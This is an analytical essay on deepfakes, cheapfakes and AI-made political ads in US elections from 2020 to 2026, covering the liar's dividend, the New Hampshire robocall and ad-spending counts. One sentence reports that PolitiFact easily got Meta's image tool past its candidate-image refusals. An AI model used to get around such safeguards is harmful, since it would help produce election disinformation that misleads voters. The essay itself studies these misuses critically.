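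In December 2023, while campaigning for the 2024 election, Trump said the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump conservatives, had used AI in a television advertisement to make him look bad. The advertisement was a montage of his verbal stumbles, which news cameras had recorded at public events years earlier. Anyone could check the montage against the original footage, as with Pelosi's speech.

In August 2024 Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had "cheated" by using AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at a Detroit airport. Reporters' own pictures and video from the rally showed thousands of people. Mert Bayar, a researcher at the University of Washington, thought the claim probably resonated with people who also believed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election, according to OPB's *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally was* (2024). Harris's campaign had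 itself made a misleading comparison that month, without AI, by contrasting one of her crowds with pictures of a Trump crowd taken at the same venue before the seats had filled.

The photograph in the Detroit case showed the success of Trump's opponent, so he was not escaping a scandal. He won the election, but there is no good evidence that either claim gained him votes. Bayar's comment explains why supporters might like the claim, but it does not show that the claim changed anyone's mind.

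A closer match to Chesney and Citron's description came in August 2026. A surveillance camera recorded Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida, going through a voter's mailbox while he was canvassing. Goodwin (2026), in *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race*, reported that Fine's office confirmed to the news site TMZ that the video showed him. But Fine later told a reporter, "It might have been an AI video." It is not known whether the remark helped him.

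Goodwin's main subject, a 25-second audio clip that surfaced on Reddit in November 2025, was harder to judge. In it, a speaker identified as Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, said the entire purpose of his campaign for Congress was to ensure American support for Israel. Moss called the clip "manipulated." Hany Farid found no sign of AI or splicing, and the file's data suggested it was recorded on an iPhone. But neither he nor a second specialist compared the voice with Moss's or could authenticate the clip.

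Moss's spokesperson would not say whether Moss denied making particular statements in the footage. His Republican opponent suggested that Moss might have been objecting to inaccurate captions that a political group had added. Moss had won his primary by then, but nobody has shown that he lied, so it would be wrong to call his win a liar's dividend.

Signed recordings could make cases like this worse at first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that once most genuine recordings carry a signature, unsigned ones become easier to deny. Someone who secretly records a politician and wants to stay anonymous may well prefer not to sign the recording.

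### The flag in Oregon

Nafisa Fai, a Democrat running to chair the Washington County Commission in Oregon, spoke at a community event in Minneapolis on 10 October 2026. Five days later an X account called End Wokeness, with 3.9 million followers, posted a 26-second clip of her in front of an upside-down American flag. Commenters called for her deportation, and a woman confronted her after a candidates' forum that evening.

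The Oregon Journalism Project called the video a deepfake in its 19 October article *Deepfake of Washington County, Oregon, Candidate Goes Viral Nationwide*. Fai had told the outlet that she did not remember checking the flag but would never display it that way. Hoodo Mohamed, who had attended, said the flag was the right way up, and the outlet had a clip that seemed to prove it. The article did not mention any forensic test of either video.

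The outlet withdrew the story the next day. Its *Editor's Note, October 20* said that readers had questioned the conflicting images and that new ones showed the flag had been upside down. It also said a Fai campaign supporter had provided the misleading video, whereas the original article had credited a screenshot from it to Fai herself. A caption in The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake — then the evidence fell apart* (2026) called the image manipulated. Slager's opinion column *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’* (2026) said Axios had also used a fake image as evidence that the flag was upright.

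The clip that reporters had called a deepfake was genuine, and the image used as evidence against it had been altered. The newsroom made an honest mistake, but whoever altered the image presumably did so deliberately. Neither the Oregon Journalism Project nor *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins* (Gibbs, 2026) identified that person. Fai denied sending an altered image, and she told Your Oregon News on 22 October that she would never have stood in front of an inverted flag on purpose. Nothing in these reports shows that she knew the image was false.

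The post that started the dispute was also misleading in calling the event a rally. Gibbs and Mohamed both described a talk encouraging young people to work hard, though Mohamed was wrong about the flag.

Fai trailed by about 5,000 votes on election night and won by 745 after officials counted the remaining ballots. Many things could have decided a race that close, and no one has shown that the deepfake claim did. The claim lasted only a day, two weeks before the election, and may have lost her votes by adding a story about a doctored image to the one about the flag.

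## What manipulated media did in US elections, 2020 to 2026

Harwell's June 2019 article on detection contains two expectations that can be checked against later elections. The researchers he interviewed feared that someone would release a deepfake at the most damaging moment, "potentially on the eve of a White House vote." Harwell himself wrote that deepfakes had not yet caused a political scandal in the United States, but that "even simple tweaks to existing videos can create turmoil," as the slowed Pelosi clip had. He was describing 2019 rather than making a forecast, but his observation implies that crude edits would continue, because people had little reason to stop making them if they already worked.

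Two of Harwell's sources worried that a fake could influence people without deceiving them. Rachel Thomas, co-founder of the machine-learning lab Fast.ai, said a fake need not be very convincing to have an impact, because people follow what others are looking at. Siwei Lyu said people watch a video even when everybody knows it is fake, and the illusion is hard to remove afterwards.

In January 2020, Harwell wrote *When doctored images are disproved, believers 'just don't care,'* about a picture that Paul Gosar, a Republican congressman from Arizona, had shown to hundreds of thousands of people. It showed President Obama shaking hands with Iran's president, which never happened. The picture had surfaced on an Egyptian Islamist website in 2013 and had appeared in television ads supporting Senator Ron Johnson. Fact-checkers had debunked it repeatedly. Gosar told his critics, "No one said this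 wasn't photoshopped."

Harwell called doctored pictures of rivals a long-standing campaign tactic, but he thought that because of the internet, a picture no longer needed a campaign's backing to get attention. His example is good evidence that Gosar didn't care, but weaker evidence about the believers in the headline, because Gosar's reply doesn't show what people who saw the picture thought before and after they learned it was fake.

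### 2020

The best-known altered videos of the 2020 campaign were cheapfakes. They included the edited State of the Union clip, the second slowed Pelosi video, and a clip of Joe Biden cut off mid-sentence so that he seemed to say "we can only re-elect Donald Trump." Biden had gone on to say that this would happen if Democrats kept attacking one another. Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, posted the clip in March, and Trump shared it.

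There is no good evidence that any deepfake mattered in 2020. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that fears about AI in the 2020 election "were not borne out." They made that judgement in one sentence and gave no count of deepfakes, but one that seriously disrupted a presidential election would have been hard to miss.

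### The New Hampshire robocall

The closest thing to the researchers' election-eve scenario came in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received a robocall two days before the state's presidential primary. In it, a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Tuquero (2024), in *Not the AI election*, reported that a New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Within days of the call, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. It also imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who had hired the magician. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of 13 felony charges in June 2025.

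Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate. The call may still have kept some people at home, and Kapoor and Narayanan considered its impact unclear. They noted that the trick worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally. They also argued that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. That is true of a fixed recording, but an impersonator could not hold a conversation with each voter, as a cloned voice might.

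Nobody repeated the trick on a large scale before the general election. Daniel Schiff, who also worked on the liar's-dividend experiments, told Tuquero that there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead people about polling places. He thought this kind of misinformation was unlikely to have decided the presidential race, which doesn't rule out smaller effects.

### Counting the fakes of 2024

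Several groups tried to count election fakes in 2024, and their totals depend heavily on how they collected them.

Kapoor and Narayanan analyzed the 78 cases on WIRED magazine's list of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Most of the campaign uses were attempts to improve campaign material, and one Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams.

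For each deceptive case, the pair estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, for example by using a photo editor or a voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video on the list used a hired actor and no AI. They concluded that getting people to see and believe false material had always been harder than making it. In their view, such material mostly reaches partisans who already agree with it, which would explain why Gosar's clumsy handshake picture could survive years of debunking.

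Their cost estimates are persuasive for a single fake but matter less for someone who wants thousands of different ones, because the gap between $1 and $300 adds up. WIRED's list contains only cases that somebody noticed, from many countries, and the authors had to infer the makers' intentions. They acknowledged that 78 cases was surprisingly low and that the list might have gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had 133 entries but began in September 2023.

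The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that teaches people how to judge information, provides the strongest support for Harwell's remark about simple edits. It catalogued known misinformation about the 2024 American election and found cheapfakes about seven times as often as AI-made content, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The catalogue probably undercounts good deepfakes, which are harder to expose than a slowed speech. But for the two types to be equally common, the project would have had to miss six of every seven AI fakes. The ratio also doesn't account for views, and one deepfake with 20 million views may matter more than seven edited clips that hardly anyone saw.

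Nick Clegg, Meta's president for global affairs, said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation Meta's fact-checkers rated. His total included misinformation on every subject, so his figure cannot be compared directly with the seven-to-one ratio.

*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) examined when deepfakes appeared. The team, mainly from Northwestern University, gathered 414 items from an academic database, fact-checking organizations and Google Alerts for the word "deepfake." They kept 231 that had appeared on social media between May and December 2024 and were still online. These included 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. A video with faked sound counted as both a video and an audio clip. Trump appeared in 48% of the items and Kamala Harris in 34%.

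The researchers called a day a spike if it had more deepfakes than the daily average plus two standard deviations:

0.87 + 2 × 4.35 ≈ 9.6.

Only six days passed that mark, all between 14 and 20 August. Together they account for 149 items, almost two thirds of the collection. The busiest was 18 August, with 50. The week was clearly unusual, but the researchers' estimate that such a day had a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸ means very little. It assumes that daily counts follow a bell curve, which counts with a median of zero and a maximum of 50 do not.

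Postiglione and colleagues concluded that spikes came before major election events, in this case the Democratic convention. Their list has the convention starting on 21 August, but it opened on the 19th, so two of the six spikes fell during it. A simpler explanation is that Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok an image generator with few restrictions on 13 August, and many pictures of politicians followed. Musk is the third most common subject in the collection, which is consistent with this explanation.

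The team said they were studying correlation, not causation. Their engagement figures count likes, comments and shares, which people also give to jokes. They also left out 59 items that were no longer online, which may have included some of the worst ones, since platforms had the most reason to remove those.

None of these collections could measure the effect on votes. They show fairly well that the deepfakes people noticed in 2024 were often satire or exaggeration, and that deliberate deception usually relied on older methods. Russian operatives hired an actress to claim that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, spread the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, through spoken claims, and the AI pictures of threatened cats came afterwards. However, Schiff thought deepfakes had effectively stirred "partisan animus,"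 which is closer to what Lyu described in 2019 than to an election-eve hoax.

He also credited the precautions. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections, and OpenAI and Meta reported that their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. But PolitiFact got Meta's tool to produce images supporting the pet-eating story with little trouble, so the refusals can be only part of the explanation.

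### The AI ads of 2026

The midterm campaigns used AI much more, and they ran the results as paid ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, published a running count of these ads.

| Count published in 2026 | Ads identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | At least $137 million |

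The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the third comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups. Deck credited the figure to Tuquero's reporting for Poynter but did not say who calculated it. It would fit as the next figure in Wesleyan's series.

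Wesleyan's staff found the ads by following news reports about AI ads, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watching for AI-made visuals in the advertising they already tracked on television, streaming services and the web. For spending, they used estimates from AdImpact, a company that monitors advertising. They warned repeatedly that the total was too low. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz said they caught obvious deepfakes but missed subtler uses. One of the obvious deepfakes showed a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Obama pats him on the back.

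The total includes any ad generated or "enhanced" with AI, which could mean an invented speech or an artificial background, so it is not a figure for deepfakes alone. It also doesn't show how much AI added to the campaigns' costs, because most of the money presumably paid for airtime that they would have bought for an ordinary ad.

Deck's report that spending had risen more than 3,000-fold since 2024 needs more caution. It would put the 2024 total below about $62,000. AI ads existed that year. The think tank Brookings described an archive that included AI video ads on Meta's platforms and a political committee's deepfake attack ad on X. Many of those were probably cheap online ads whose cost nobody estimated carefully, so the increase was huge but the 3,000-fold figure is unreliable.

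In Wesleyan's September count, pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 80% of the ads and pro-Democratic sponsors for 11%. A search that finds mostly conspicuous AI could exaggerate this gap if Democrats used the tools more discreetly. But reporters who asked campaigns about their use of AI found a similar gap. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that the National Republican Senatorial Committee was using AI to create ads and had already released more than half a dozen against Democrats.

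### Labels

In Wesleyan's September count, 69% of the ads had no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the share without a disclaimer was over 70% by October. The real share was probably higher, because Wesleyan searched for disclaimers and so was sure to find a larger proportion of the labelled ads than of the unlabelled ones.

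No federal rule requires such a label, and neither do many states. Campaigns also have a reason to avoid labels. In an experiment that Scott Brennen, one of its researchers, discussed with Marketplace (2024), AI labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who had used AI. This happened when people judged nonpartisan candidates or those from their own party, but not necessarily when they judged the other party's. The drop was small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label. A label can't correct a false impression if the voter overlooks it, so a 100% labelling rate would have helped less than it sounds.

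### Who makes them now

An unknown editor slowed the Pelosi clip in 2019, and an obscure Facebook page spread it. By 2026, campaigns, party committees and the White House were often making manipulated media under their own names.

The change was gradual. Johnson's supporters had put the fake handshake on television years before, and Scavino worked in the White House when he posted the Biden clip. In August 2024 Trump shared AI pictures of women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts, mixed with real photographs of one supporter, to suggest that Taylor Swift's fans supported him. Harwell and his Post colleague Sarah Ellison reported in March 2025 that the new administration was running its press operation like a team of influencers, sending memes and videos straight to the public. A year later, Axios described the White House's AI posts as setting the tone for the whole party.

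In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong that had been altered to show her sobbing. Federal agents had arrested Levy Armstrong, a civil-rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had already posted the original, in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. Asked about the alteration, the White House pointed to a post by one of its communications staff saying that "the memes will continue." Gosar had given much the same answer six years earlier, but this time it came from the government, about someone it was prosecuting.

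FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests that other Republicans felt free to use AI because Trump was fond of it. That is plausible, but the tools also got better and cheaper over the same two years, so the two causes are hard to separate.

In 2019 it was news that the Pelosi clip was altered. A fact-check can reveal less when an ad names its sponsor and the sponsor doesn't claim the footage is real, because the sponsor may readily admit that it is AI.

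### Did the ads move voters?

Most of the evidence on 2026 doesn't measure the effect of manipulated media, so it can't show that there was none. Two weeks after the election, Leticia Bode and Katie Groome wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that "fundamental questions remain" about how reliable and effective AI is in elections. They were summarizing a meeting of researchers held just before the vote. Wesleyan counted ads and dollars, which measure campaigns' effort rather than its results.

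Even a direct test can miss an effect large enough to matter. Suppose researchers show an AI attack ad to 1,000 voters and a neutral video to another 1,000, and the electorate is evenly split. The standard error of the difference in support between the groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points, which makes the usual 95% margin of error about 4.4 points either way. An ad that moved one voter in a hundred would normally disappear inside that margin, although one point can decide a close race. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need roughly 39,000 people in each group.

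An ad might also work without changing what anyone believes. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, argued in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that watching a politician do something bad can leave viewers with "negative emotions" even when they know the scene is synthetic. Lyu had said nearly the same thing in 2019. The hypothesis is reasonable, and ordinary attack ads rely on something similar, but a survey that measures only whether people were fooled would not detect this effect.

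The Texas Senate race shows how little an election result can add to what we know about the effects of manipulated media. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that candidates used AI to mock opponents in the primaries, after a bill requiring disclosure failed to become law. Months before the general election, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads about the Democrat, James Talarico. In one, a lifelike Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" as a woman hurries three children past him. PolitiFact asked the group about the ads and got no reply.

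Other advertising in the race dwarfed those six videos. Advertisers spent more than $112 million on the race between 8 and 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). Outside groups supplied 82.5% of that, or about $92 million, while the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, spent almost nothing. The $187 million that campaigns spent on AI ads nationwide is less than twice what advertisers spent on this one race in those twenty days. Nobody could tell from the final margin in Texas how much a fake video of Talarico contributed to it.
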